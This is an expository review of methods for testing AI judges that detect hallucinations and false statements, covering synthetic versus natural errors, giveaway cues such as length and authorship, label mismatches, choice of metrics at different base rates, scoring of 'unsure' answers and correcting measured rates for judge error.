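*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of tests for hallucination detectors, calls errors that testers create "synthetic" and errors that models make in ordinary use "natural". Testers can control how many synthetic errors of each type they have, but a judge that catches these may not catch natural ones. A compromise is to provoke a model into making errors instead of writing them. For the dataset PsiloQA, for example, researchers withheld the information that a model needed to answer a question, so the model often made something up.

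### Word swaps and deletions in the software definitions

Ejaz and colleagues used two of these methods. Their program first tried to delete one phrase, such as "of a neural network", from each definition. This produced 2,678 false definitions. When it couldn't make a suitable deletion, it replaced words with related words that were not synonyms, which produced another 1,940. The program also exchanged fixed pairs such as "source" and "target".

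All six configurations caught more word swaps than deletions. The table shows the three with the highest overall balanced accuracy, and the last two columns combine their results with their accuracy on genuine definitions.

| Judge | Word swaps caught | Deletions caught | Balanced accuracy, swaps only | Balanced accuracy, deletions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 83.2% | 48.4% | 79% | 61% |
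| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 98.3% | 91.6% | 68% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 99.0% | 93.9% | 66% | 64% |

Opus would have clearly beaten the other two if all the false items had been word swaps, but would have finished behind both if all had been deletions. Its overall accuracy of 63.0% on false items therefore depends on the mix, which was 58% deletions.

The method also matters for GPT-5.2. Its d′, which takes into account how often it rejects genuine definitions, falls from 1.89 on swaps to 1.11 on deletions, while Opus's falls from 1.62 to 0.62. GPT-5.2's catch rate was only five points lower on deletions than on swaps, but that gap is a poor guide to the method's effect because the model rejected two-thirds of the genuine definitions and so was bound to catch most false ones of any kind.

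These comparisons assume that each judge had the same false-alarm rate on definitions that received a deletion as on those that received a swap. That may not be true, because the program swapped words only where a deletion had failed. The swaps could also make a definition too easy to reject. In the definition of "ontology", the program changed three nouns, which left a structure for describing "a domain of aspects". A judge could reject that phrase as nonsense without knowing what an ontology is. Applying both methods to the same definitions, with only one word changed in each swap, would give a fairer comparison.

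### False or only incomplete

Deletions may also be harder to catch because some shortened definitions are still correct. Ejaz and colleagues acknowledge that a deletion leaves a definition incomplete without introducing anything wrong. All six configurations accepted the same 69 falsified definitions, and 62 of these were deletions.

One way to decide whether a shortened definition is false is to look for something that fits the new wording but isn't the thing being defined. The standard's definition of "conversational" describes interaction between a user and a system that resembles human dialogue. Without the words "between the user and the system", the definition could also cover two programs exchanging messages, so it is arguably too broad.

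A counterexample is harder to find for "demand paging", a technique that moves pages of data from auxiliary storage to main storage only when a running program needs them. The program that altered the definitions deleted "to main storage". Opus accepted the shortened version, even though its explanation mentioned main memory. Ejaz and colleagues count this as an error in which the explanation contained the information needed to spot the omission but did not affect the verdict. But a human expert might also fill in the obvious destination and call the definition correct.

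For claims that aren't definitions, whether a deletion can make a true claim false depends on what it removes. "Attendance rose 48% in 2024" becomes "Attendance rose in 2024", which must be true if the original was. "The drug is safe for adults" becomes "The drug is safe", which is a stronger claim and may be false.

Wrong labels of this kind can change a judge's score considerably. If a fifth of the 2,678 shortened definitions were still correct and Opus accepted all of them, its accuracy on the rest would be about 60% instead of 48%. If a judge rejected the still-correct definitions, the test would count those false alarms as correct rejections.

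People also disagree about borderline items. In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), experts checking machine-written summaries could label a passage "questionable" if readers might reasonably differ over it, or "benign" if it added something that the source didn't support but that a reader would accept. The experts' agreement was 0.68 when their labels were sorted into acceptable and unwanted, and 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Testers who use deletions should likewise put incomplete items in a separate group and exclude them when calculating accuracy on false items.

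### When style gives the answer away

If all the false items are machine-written and all the true ones are human-written, a judge can get every item right by recognising machine writing. Balanced accuracy does not correct for this, because the shortcut raises accuracy on both true and false items.

In an early demonstration, *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on human-written real news, human-written fake news and fake news written by ChatGPT. They then tested the classifiers on all three and on real stories that ChatGPT had paraphrased. The table shows how often one classifier, RoBERTa-Large, was right about celebrity news.

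| | Real news | Fake news |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-written** | 81% | 78% |
| **Machine-written** | 24% | 99.9% |

The classifier called three-quarters of the paraphrased real stories fake. Its balanced accuracy would have been 90% on a test that combined human-written real news with machine-written fake news, but 51%, about the same as guessing, on a test with the authorship reversed.

Adding paraphrased real stories to the training data raised accuracy on machine-written real news from 24% to 91%, and on human-written fake news from 78% to 84%.

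*Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (Su, Cardie and Nakov, 2023) used the same four groups to test how the mix of training articles affects a classifier. When all the real articles in training were machine-written and all the fake ones human-written, RoBERTa-Large caught only 4% of machine-written fakes. When a third of the fake training articles were machine-written, it caught 98%. Training on human-written articles alone gave fairly even results across the four groups, so the classifier could learn something about fake news besides who wrote it.

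These classifiers learned the shortcut because authorship predicted the label in their training data. A general-purpose model that receives only a prompt hasn't had this training and may not use the same shortcut. Testers can check for it by filling all four cells of the table and comparing the judge's false-alarm rates on human-written and machine-written truths.

The four groups don't isolate truth perfectly, because the machine-written real stories were paraphrased and the machine-written fakes were mostly invented. They also leave out mixed authorship. In MBZUAI's *Facts and fabrications* (2024), Nakov points out that a person may write a text and have a machine polish it, or the reverse. Testing a judge on current news may require a separate group for such articles.

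### Length and wording

Length can reveal which items are false even when a model wrote all of them. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examines 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about company filings, with one faithful and one hallucinated answer in each pair. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. No hallucinated answer was shorter than 28 words, while half of the faithful ones had 25 words or fewer. A program that called every answer of 28 words or more false would therefore catch all the hallucinations and accept at least half of the faithful answers, giving it a balanced accuracy of at least 75% from length alone.

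A length difference between true and false items can arise without any flaw in how testers made them. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that incorrect answers from the model Mistral tended to be longer than correct ones, and that length alone often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors. Long answers contain more claims that could be wrong, so length may be a real clue to errors in actual use. However, an AI judge labeled the answers, and a bias against long answers would have produced the same pattern.

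The same length pattern appears in HaluEval, a widely used test whose builders told ChatGPT to write wrong answers that sounded plausible. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) criticise HaluEval more strongly in *PARALLAX*, using a baseline that measures how many words a hallucinated answer shares with the correct one and gives rarer words more weight. The baseline reached an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval and between 0.69 and 0.89 on three other tests that supply ready-made answers. On two tests in which models answered freely, it scored about 0.50, which is chance.

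This is a serious problem for detectors that are given both answers, the setting Hussain and Kantarcioglu criticise. It is less informative about a judge that is given one answer at a time, because the baseline needs the correct answer for comparison. Comparing the correct answer with itself gives a perfect match, so a high score is almost guaranteed. A baseline given only what the judge is given would be a better check for such a judge.

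### Testing for giveaway cues

The simplest precaution is to use pairs of items that differ only in the fact, such as "Attendance rose 48%" and "Attendance rose 35%." A judge that relies on length or style will give both items the same answer and get exactly one right. Testers can count the pairs in which the judge accepts the true version and rejects the false one. They should show the two versions separately so that the judge can't compare them.

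Pairs of true and false statements are useful only if the editing doesn't show which one is false. A clumsy word swap reveals the false version, and so does having a model rewrite only that version. Running both versions through the same process helps, so if a model writes the false items, the same model should also write the true ones, with the same instructions about length and tone.

Human editing can leave traces too, as it did in FEVER, a large fact-checking dataset. Each claim is labelled as supported, refuted or not settled by evidence from Wikipedia. People made many of the false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negative. In the training data, 83% of the claims containing "did not" were labelled as refuted. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to predict the labels using only the claims, without the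 evidence. It labelled 61.7% of them correctly, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label.

Some of that success could have come from knowledge about the world, which may let a model identify a false claim without the evidence. To check, Schuster and colleagues trained two versions of a simpler classifier, one starting with word representations that carry some knowledge from earlier training and the other with random ones. The first scored 57.3% and the second 54.1%, so wording probably explains most of the result.

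They then built a test that makes the wording of a claim useless. One original claim says that Tim Roth is an English actor, and its evidence agrees. They wrote a second claim that he is American, with altered evidence to match. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives two supported pairs and two refuted ones:

| | Evidence that he is English | Evidence that he is American |
|---|---|---|
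| **"Tim Roth is an English actor"** | Supported | Refuted |
| **"Tim Roth is an American actor"** | Refuted | Supported |

Every claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a judge that ignores the evidence is right half the time. The accuracy of NSMN, the leading FEVER system, fell from 81.8% on ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.7% on the new pairs.

This design suits judges that decide whether a document supports a claim, but not judges of what is true in the world, because altering the evidence doesn't change the fact that Tim Roth is English. A modern model that has learned this fact may reject the claim that he is American even when the document supports it. That would be an error in the document task but wouldn't show that the model had relied on wording.

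Testers should also run simple baselines on their own items. One baseline can use only an item's length, and another only its punctuation and common words, much like the 40-word classifier that Thibault and colleagues used to look for mismatched topics. If the judge is supposed to use evidence, a third can use only the claim. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that a claim-only model scored 79% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims, compared with 92% for a model that also used the evidence. Testers should train each baseline on part of the set and test it on the rest. If the set has equal numbers of true and false items, each baseline should be right about half the time.

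A baseline that does much better shows only that a judge could use the cue. To find out whether it does, testers can compare the judge's results within each label. If it rejects long true items much more often than short true items on similar subjects, length is probably affecting its verdicts.

### Errors from real conversations

Natural errors lack the traces that editing leaves, and they resemble the errors a judge will face in use. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) presents AuthenHallu, a dataset of 400 real English conversations between people and chatbots, each with two questions and two answers. People labelled all 800 answers and found hallucinations in 251 (31.4%).

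Ren and colleagues then tested six open-weight models as judges. They report precision, the share of flagged answers that were hallucinated, and recall, which here is accuracy on false items. Readers can calculate the accuracy on true items from these two figures and the number of hallucinated answers.

| Judge | Accuracy on true items | Accuracy on false items | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
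| Qwen-3-32B | 83% | 65% | 74% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 28% | 60% |

Ren and colleagues argue that errors produced on request differ from those in real use and may make tests unrepresentative. That is plausible, but they did not give the same judges a set of errors produced on request, so their results don't show how large the difference is. A direct test would use the same questions for both kinds of error.

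Natural errors are also harder to label. Three people independently labelled half of the conversations, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One person labelled the other half. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may therefore be cases that people would also disagree about. The conversations date from 2023, and newer chatbots probably make different mistakes, so testers need to keep collecting new conversations.

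Test results also depend on how testers select natural errors. Bao and colleagues concentrated on summaries over which five detectors disagreed, and the best detector they tested had a balanced accuracy of only 58%. Low scores are partly a result of this selection, because when five detectors split three to two, at least two of them must be wrong. The set is useful for studying hard cases, but it doesn't measure how often a detector fails on ordinary summaries.

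### Matching the label to the judge's question

To get naturally written false answers, *Eval-Pair Matrix* planted errors in the source passages that models answered from. A model rewrote each question's passages to support a false answer, in one case changing a 48% rise in attendance in the main US women's basketball league to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the questions from the rewritten passages, then judged all the answers against the original passages. Of the 300 sets of passages, 275 passed checks that the rewriting was consistent, changed the answer and left no trace of the original fact.

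With this method, the same models wrote the answers with and without the planted error, and nobody told them to write falsehoods, so a judge can't use authorship to guess the label. But many of the answers that avoided the error were refusals, so the two groups still looked different in that way.

The labels caused a bigger problem, because they recorded only whether an answer had repeated the planted claim, while the judges had to flag any factual error. Going by the labels, 19% of the verdicts on answers that had avoided the planted claim were false alarms. But a human reviewer checked 25 of these apparent false alarms and found some other error in 22 of the answers. For example, a judge correctly flagged an answer that had avoided a planted claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but wrongly linked the commission to lease-accounting rules that came from a different body.

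The labels also made the number of misses look too high. The reviewer checked nine apparent misses, and in three of them the answer had not repeated the planted claim. The reviewer picked cases to explain the disagreements, not to estimate how common each kind was, and no second person checked the decisions. The actual false-alarm rate is therefore unknown, though it is probably well below 19%.

The labels must use the same standard as the judge. Testers would break this rule if they used AuthenHallu unchanged to test a judge of factual truth. Only 157 of its 251 hallucinated answers conflict with facts about the world. Another 85 conflict with the user's request, and some of these answer a different question from the one the user asked. Such an answer can be entirely true. Summaries can have the same problem. In an example from Bao and colleagues, the source says that water has a smell,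 so a summary that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful to the source.

Testers can fix a mismatch between the label and the question by changing either one. If the judge has to find any error, the label must cover every claim in the item. If the label covers only a planted claim, the prompt should ask only about that claim. Items with the narrower question take much less work to label, but the question directs the judge to the planted claim, so the results may overstate how many errors the judge would find on its own.

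## Choosing a score that fits the use

Testers often want a single score to choose between a judge that catches more falsehoods and one that raises fewer false alarms, but the choice can depend on which score they use. Balanced accuracy and Youden's J work well for someone who uses a judge to compare models. Someone who acts on individual flags also needs to know what share of the flags are right, which depends on how common false items are.

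### How the mix changes the scores

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true items and catches 80% of false ones. On a set of 500 true and 500 false items, it catches 400 false items, misses 100 and raises 50 false alarms. On a set of 950 true and 50 false items, it catches 40, misses 10 and raises 95 false alarms.

F1 combines precision, the share of "false" verdicts that are right, with recall, which here is accuracy on false items:

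F1 = 2 × catches / (2 × catches + misses + false alarms)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "true" and "false" verdicts. Cohen's kappa measures how much more the judge agrees with the correct labels than would be expected by chance.

| Score | Half of items false | 5% of items false |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on true items | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on false items (recall) | 80% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |
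| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Overall accuracy | 85% | 89.5% |
| Precision | 89% | 30% |
| F1 for "false" verdicts | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| F1 for "true" verdicts | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.39 |

The judge is equally good in both columns, but only the first four scores stay the same. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) uses the same two error rates with even rarer false items, one in a thousand. Precision then falls to 0.8% and F1 to 0.016, while balanced accuracy remains 85%.

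A precision or F1 score from one test therefore can't be compared with one from a test with a different mix of true and false statements. Anyone who knows the judge's two error rates can calculate the other scores for any mix.

Overall accuracy rises in the second column but is still below the 95% that a program would score by accepting everything.

F1 also depends on which label the testers call positive. On the set with 5% false items, the same verdicts give an F1 of 0.43 or 0.94, depending on that choice. Another problem is that the formula leaves out true items that the judge correctly accepts. Baygin and colleagues give the example of a judge with 90 catches, 10 misses and 10 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.90 whether it correctly accepted 10,000 true items or none, even though in the second case it rejected all ten true items in the test.

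Macro-F1 includes correct acceptances, but it can still rank a different judge first than balanced accuracy does. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports both scores for judges of machine-written summaries. On the difficult FaithBench summaries, OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest balanced accuracy of the existing methods, at 68.8%, and a macro-F1 of 60.7%. A much smaller detector called HHEM had the highest macro-F1, at 63.7%, and a balanced accuracy of 66.7%.

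### Comparing models with Youden's J

Many testers use a judge to find out which of several models makes more false statements. Collot and colleagues argue that Youden's J is the right score for this purpose. An imperfect judge makes good and bad models look more alike, as the example judge of programming feedback did, and J measures by how much. By the equation that Jain and colleagues used for acceptance rates, a judge with accuracy *a* on false items and false-alarm rate *f* gives:

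measured difference = (*a* − *f*) × real difference

The factor *a* − *f* is Youden's J. For the judge in the table above, J is 0.70. If one model gives false answers 10% of the time and another 30%, the judge labels 17% and 31% of their answers false. The real difference of 20 percentage points shrinks to 14. A judge with a J of zero would make every model look the same, and one with a negative J would reverse their order.

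Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so it and J always rank judges in the same order. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy because its scale is more familiar.

The researchers tested this advice in a simulation with 100,000 rounds. Each round had three imaginary judges and five imaginary models, and between 1% and 50% of each model's answers broke a rule. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. They then calculated each score on a separate labelled set and checked how often it ranked that judge first.

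| Score used to pick the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Overall accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

Balanced accuracy also had the smallest average loss when the researchers changed the size of the labelled set or made violations rare in it. But the size of its advantage may not carry over to real judges. The simulation drew each judge's detection rate and false-alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing, and few people choosing between real judges would have a shortlist like that.

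A higher J also doesn't guarantee that a judge compares models better, because J doesn't account for random noise. In another of Collot and colleagues' examples, a fifth of the items break a rule. Judge A catches 25% of the violations and flags 2.5% of the clean items, while judge B catches 20% and flags none of the clean items. Judge A has the higher J, 0.225 to 0.20, and Collot and colleagues call it the better judge.

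But A flags 7% of all items as violations, while B flags only 4%. The share a judge flags varies more from sample to sample as that share rises toward 50%. A's measured differences between models would be about 12% larger than B's but also about 30% noisier, so A would need about a third more answers than B to tell apart two models with violation rates near 20%.

Collot and colleagues also acknowledge that a judge may favour its own answers or those of related models. Its error rates then depend on which model it is judging, and no choice of score will fix that.

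### When one error costs more than the other

Collot and colleagues' main example compares two judges on 1,000 items, 83 of which are violations.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, of 917 clean items | 133 | 69 |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |
| Overall accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Precision | 32% | 41% |

A scores higher on balanced accuracy, and B scores higher on the other three measures. A catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra catch. A is therefore the better choice only if missing a violation is more than four times as bad as flagging a clean item.

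Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the two error rates, but not to individual errors. With 83 violations and 917 clean items, one miss lowers balanced accuracy as much as about 11 false alarms do. In overall accuracy, one miss counts the same as one false alarm. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, B is the better judge, and choosing by balanced accuracy gives the wrong one. A is better if a miss is six times as bad, and then choosing by overall accuracy gives the wrong one.

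Testers who can estimate these costs should compare judges by expected cost instead, where *p* is the share of false items:

cost per item = *p* × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

The same formula can help testers set a judge's threshold. Baygin and colleagues used artificial data in which 10% of items were positive, which here means false, and a miss cost 20 times as much as a false alarm. They chose thresholds on one set of 2,000 items and measured the results on another. The costs below are per 1,000 items, in units of one false alarm. The last column is calculated from their figures.

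| Rule for choosing the threshold | Accuracy on false items | False-alarm rate | Cost if a miss costs 20 | Cost if a miss costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 78% | 3.7% | 473.5 | 55.5 |
| Highest Youden's J | 89% | 9.8% | 308 | 99 |
| Lowest cost, with a miss at 20 | 92% | 13.3% | 279.5 | 127.5 |
| Catch at least 95% of false items | 95% | 19.3% | 274 | 179 |

The threshold with the highest F1 has the highest penalty of the four if each miss counts as 20, and the lowest if each miss counts as 1. The rule designed to minimize the penalty came a close second on the new items, because the best threshold for one sample is rarely exactly the best for another.

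### Flagging single items when most are true

A platform that checks individual posts or citations needs to know how likely each flag is to be right. Suppose 2% of the material is false, and a judge flags 95% of false items and 5% of true ones. Out of 10,000 items, 200 are false, and the judge flags 190 of them. It also wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 true items. Only 190 of its 680 flags, or about 28%, are right.

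In general:

share of flags that are right = *p* × *a* / [*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

This is the precision the judge would have at base rate *p*. Here it is only 28%, even though balanced accuracy is 95%. Assuming that a 95% accurate judge is right about 95% of its flags is the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) discusses for datasets built by automatic detectors.

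When false items are this rare, catching more of them hardly raises the share of flags that are correct. If the judge caught all 200, that share would rise only from 28% to 29%. If its false-alarm rate instead fell from 5% to 1%, the share would rise to 66%. For at least half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate can't be higher than about 1.9%.

A judge with low precision can still be useful if people check its flags. In this example, a reviewer would find 190 of the 200 false items by reading the 680 flagged items instead of all 10,000. But if the platform deleted everything the judge flagged, it would delete 490 true items along with the 190 false ones.

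Judges of citations have this problem. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether AI models and other tools could tell real bibliography entries from fabricated or altered ones. About 54% of the entries in its main test were false. The table adds a program that calls every entry false, and the last column shows what the results would be if only 2% of entries were false.

| Judge | False entries caught | Real entries flagged | F1 in the test | Balanced accuracy | Flags that would be right at 2% false |
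|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 0.89 | 88% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 0.73 | 60% | 3% |
| Always answers "false" | 100% | 100% | 0.70 | 50% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 0.63 | 71% | 16% |

Claude and DeepSeek caught almost the same share of false entries, but DeepSeek flagged more than four times as many real ones.

DeepSeek has a higher F1 score than Gemini, and so does the program that reads nothing. Among 10,000 citations, 200 of them false, DeepSeek would raise about 6,900 false alarms and Gemini about 490. But Gemini would miss more than half of the false citations, so it would suit a conference with few reviewers better than one that wants to find nearly every fabrication.

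The best system in the study uses a rule-based program to check each entry against databases and passes only the uncertain ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6. It caught 99.0% of the false entries and flagged 3.7% of the real ones. But if 2% of entries were false, only about 35% of its flags would be right. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so they treat the system's measured performance as an upper limit.

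The true base rate may be well below 2%. Kim and colleagues cite an audit that found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Most papers have dozens of citations, so far fewer than 2% of all citations were fabricated, unless the audit missed a great many.

### Detection at a fixed false-alarm limit

Another way to compare judges for this kind of work is to set a maximum false-alarm rate and see how many false items each judge catches within it. *SYNCRED-BENCH* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for detectors of AI-generated images, with a 5% limit. It used 600 AI-generated images of things like official notices, receipts and news pages, and 450 real images of similar kinds.

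If a detector flagged no more than 5% of the real images, they kept its original result. Otherwise, they used the confidence it gave with each answer to raise its threshold until it met the limit.

| Detector | AI images caught | Real images flagged | AI images caught within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive AI, a commercial service | 75.2% | 0.9% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% | 69.5% |
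| GPT-4o | 20.7% | 9.6% | 0% |
| AI-vs-Real, an open-source detector | 78.7% | 69.1% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 86.3% | 79.6% | 0% |

Llama and AI-vs-Real had the highest scores of all 21 systems on the AI-generated images alone, but they caught almost none of those images within the limit. The 15 general-purpose models caught 10.5% on average within the limit, the three commercial services 57.6%, and the three open-source detectors less than 5%.

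The method is less fair to some detectors than to others. Yang and colleagues made detectors stricter if they exceeded the false-alarm limit, but did not loosen those that were well below it. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged only 0.4% of real images and caught 12.7% of AI-generated ones, and it might have caught more if it had been made less strict. The results also depend on how well each model's confidence ratings separate right flags from wrong ones. If a model gives nearly all its flags the same confidence, raising the threshold removes right and wrong flags together. That may be why GPT-4o fell to zero, although its false-alarm rate was less than twice the limit.

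The test also measures whether an image is AI-generated, not whether what it shows is true. A real photograph can carry a false claim, and an AI-generated chart can be accurate. The scoring method still works just as well for judges of truth.

A 5% limit on false alarms may be too generous when false items are rare. If 2% of images were AI-generated, a detector that caught all of them but also flagged 5% of the real images would be wrong on 71% of its flags. Testers should set the limit based on the base rate they expect and the number of false alarms their reviewers can handle.

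### False alarms in an education product

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, found that false alarms had become the main problem with its judges. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 judges that check the AI's replies for different faults, such as factual errors, bias or excessive praise. Staff review the flags to decide whether the product needs to change.

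Over six months, these judges made 2.5 million checks and flagged 140,000 failures. A second AI model re-examined the flags and did not confirm 94% of them. That alone doesn't prove the flags were wrong, because the second model could have been too lenient. But a closer review of 4,002 flags on a set of artificial test cases found that only 24, or 0.6%, were right.

In another incident, a supplier upgraded the model used to judge factual accuracy, and the share of replies that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The staff had to investigate to confirm that the judge had changed rather than the replies.

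The company made three kinds of change:

- For most of the judges, it ran the same model up to five times and raised a flag only if every run failed the reply.
- It chose the model for each judge separately.
- It rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear or widespread faults counted as failures.

On the same test cases, the judges then raised 88 flags, of which 43, or 49%, were right.

Each of the 21 judges checked 2,482 cases, for about 52,000 verdicts in all. False flags fell from about 7.6% of these verdicts to 0.1%. This would raise balanced accuracy by less than four points if detection stayed the same, but it raised precision from 0.6% to 49%, an improvement a reviewer would notice.

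These figures also support Rohlfs and colleagues' warning that when failures are rare, false alarms can far outnumber them even at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, the judges would have raised about 520 false flags alongside the 43 correct ones.

To check that the judges still caught serious faults, the company wrote 570 deliberately obvious failures. The new versions caught all of them, while some old versions had caught as few as 73% of their cases. This test doesn't show how many subtler faults the judges now miss. Requiring every run to agree can only reduce the number of flags, including correct ones, and the looser instructions probably also reduced flags on borderline faults.

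The improvement in precision is also somewhat uncertain. The company used the same 2,482 cases to choose the new settings and to measure the result, so the judges may do worse on new cases. Staff checked all 88 later flags by hand but dismissed some of the earlier ones using fixed rules, which may have hidden some real failures. Even so, such errors are unlikely to explain most of the drop from 4,002 flags to 88.

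### Scoring "unsure" answers

The scores above are for tests where every verdict is "true" or "false". If a judge can also answer "unsure", its score depends on how testers treat those answers. In the headline test by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT 3.5 answered "unsure" for 13 of the 20 true headlines and 2 of the 20 false ones.

| Treatment of "unsure" | Accuracy on true items | Accuracy on false items | Balanced accuracy |
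|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as wrong | 15% (3 of 20) | 90% (18 of 20) | 52.5% |
| Leave it out | 43% (3 of 7) | 100% (18 of 18) | 71% |
| Count it as "false" | 15% (3 of 20) | 100% (20 of 20) | 57.5% |
| Count it as "true" | 80% (16 of 20) | 90% (18 of 20) | 85% |

ChatGPT's score on the same 40 answers can range from barely better than a coin toss to fairly good, depending on how "unsure" is counted. The right way to count it depends on what happens to the unsure headlines, as it did for GPT-4o's missing verdicts on news claims. "Unsure" has the same effect as "false" if a site publishes only what the judge confirms, and the same effect as "true" if the site removes only what the judge rejects.

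Leaving out unsure answers can also reward a judge for rarely giving a definite answer. In 2024, DeVerna and colleagues repeated the test through OpenAI's programming interface, once with the original prompt and once with a prompt that allowed only "true" or "false".

| Version | Share unsure | Accuracy, leaving out "unsure" | Accuracy, counting "unsure" as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, 2023 | 37.5% | 84% | 52.5% |
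| Original prompt, 2024 | 77.5% | 100% | 22.5% |
| Forced choice, 2024 | 0% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The two methods rank the three versions in opposite orders. The version that scored 100% gave a verdict on only nine headlines and confirmed one of the 20 true ones. DeVerna and colleagues left out the unsure answers when they concluded that forcing a choice did not improve accuracy. If "unsure" counts as wrong, forcing a choice raised the 2024 model's accuracy from 22.5% to 62.5%, although the model still rejected 13 of the 20 true headlines.

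A fairer comparison uses coverage, the share of items on which the judge gives a verdict. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) tested a fact-checking system built on GPT-5.4 that could decline to decide. It gave verdicts on 89 of 95 claims, a coverage of 93.7%, and got 97.8% of those right. Counting the six undecided claims as wrong lowers its accuracy to 91.6%.

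The same model with ordinary web search and no option to decline got 97.9% of all 95 claims right, so declining the six claims did not visibly improve accuracy. But each version gave only two wrong verdicts, so the test is too small to rule out a benefit on harder claims.

Readers also need to check that a paper treats every judge's unsure answers in the same way. Kim and colleagues left out the AI models' uncertain verdicts on citations but counted their own program's uncertain verdicts as "valid". The program caught 82.0% of the false entries under that rule, and 99.2%, with 86% coverage, under the rule they used for the models.

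Evaluators should report coverage separately for true and false items, because a judge may be unsure about one kind far more often than the other. ChatGPT's coverage in the original headline test was 62.5% overall, but 90% on false headlines and 35% on true ones.

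## Correcting a measured rate for the judge's errors

Testers often measure a model's truthfulness as the share of its statements that a judge labels true. Lee and colleagues show that this share is usually wrong, however many statements the judge reads, because it falls when the judge labels true statements false and rises when the judge makes the opposite error. Testers who know the rates of both errors can correct the share.

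### How the errors change the measured share

The equation that Jain and colleagues fitted to 14 judges at once also works for one judge whose error rates are known. If *g* is the real share of true statements, and *t* and *a* are the judge's accuracy on true and false items, the share it labels true, *s*, is:

*s* = *g* × *t* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *a*)

In Lee and colleagues' example, the judge accepts 90% of true statements and catches 70% of false ones. The table compares this judge with GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which accepted 16.3% of the genuine software definitions and caught 96.2% of the falsified ones.

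| Real share of true statements | Share labelled true by Lee and colleagues' judge | Share labelled true by GPT-5.2, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 3.8% |
| 40% | 54% | 8.8% |
| 75% | 75% | 13.2% |
| 80% | 78% | 13.8% |
| 100% | 90% | 16.3% |

The first judge makes a model look better than it is if less than 75% of the model's statements are true, and worse if more than 75% are. The judge wrongly rejects 10% of true statements and wrongly accepts 30% of false ones. When exactly 75% of the statements are true, each type of error affects 7.5% of all statements, so the errors cancel out.

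GPT-5.2's errors cancel out only when about 4% of statements are true, so using it as a judge would make almost any real model look much less accurate than it is. A model that is right 80% of the time would score 13.8% and one that is right 40% of the time would score 8.8%, shrinking the real gap of 40 points to five.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Solving the equation for *g* gives the correction:

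*g* = (*s* + *a* − 1) / (*t* + *a* − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the model that scored 13.8% with GPT-5.2, it gives (0.138 + 0.962 − 1) / (0.163 + 0.962 − 1), or 0.100 / 0.125, which equals the correct rate of 80%.

The denominator is Youden's J. No correction is possible when J is zero, and dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the measurements. GPT-5.2's J is 0.125, so a one-point error in the raw score becomes an eight-point error in the corrected score. If its accuracy on true items were 17.3% instead of 16.3%, the same raw score would mean that 74% of the statements were true, not 80%. Chance errors can also push the result below 0% or above 100%, in which case Lee and colleagues' program reports 0% or 100%.

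The correction doesn't change the ranking of models scored by the same judge if the judge is better than chance and its error rates are the same for every model. It also doesn't make two models easier to tell apart, because it increases the random noise by the same factor as the gap between them.

### What a test on falsehoods alone leaves unknown

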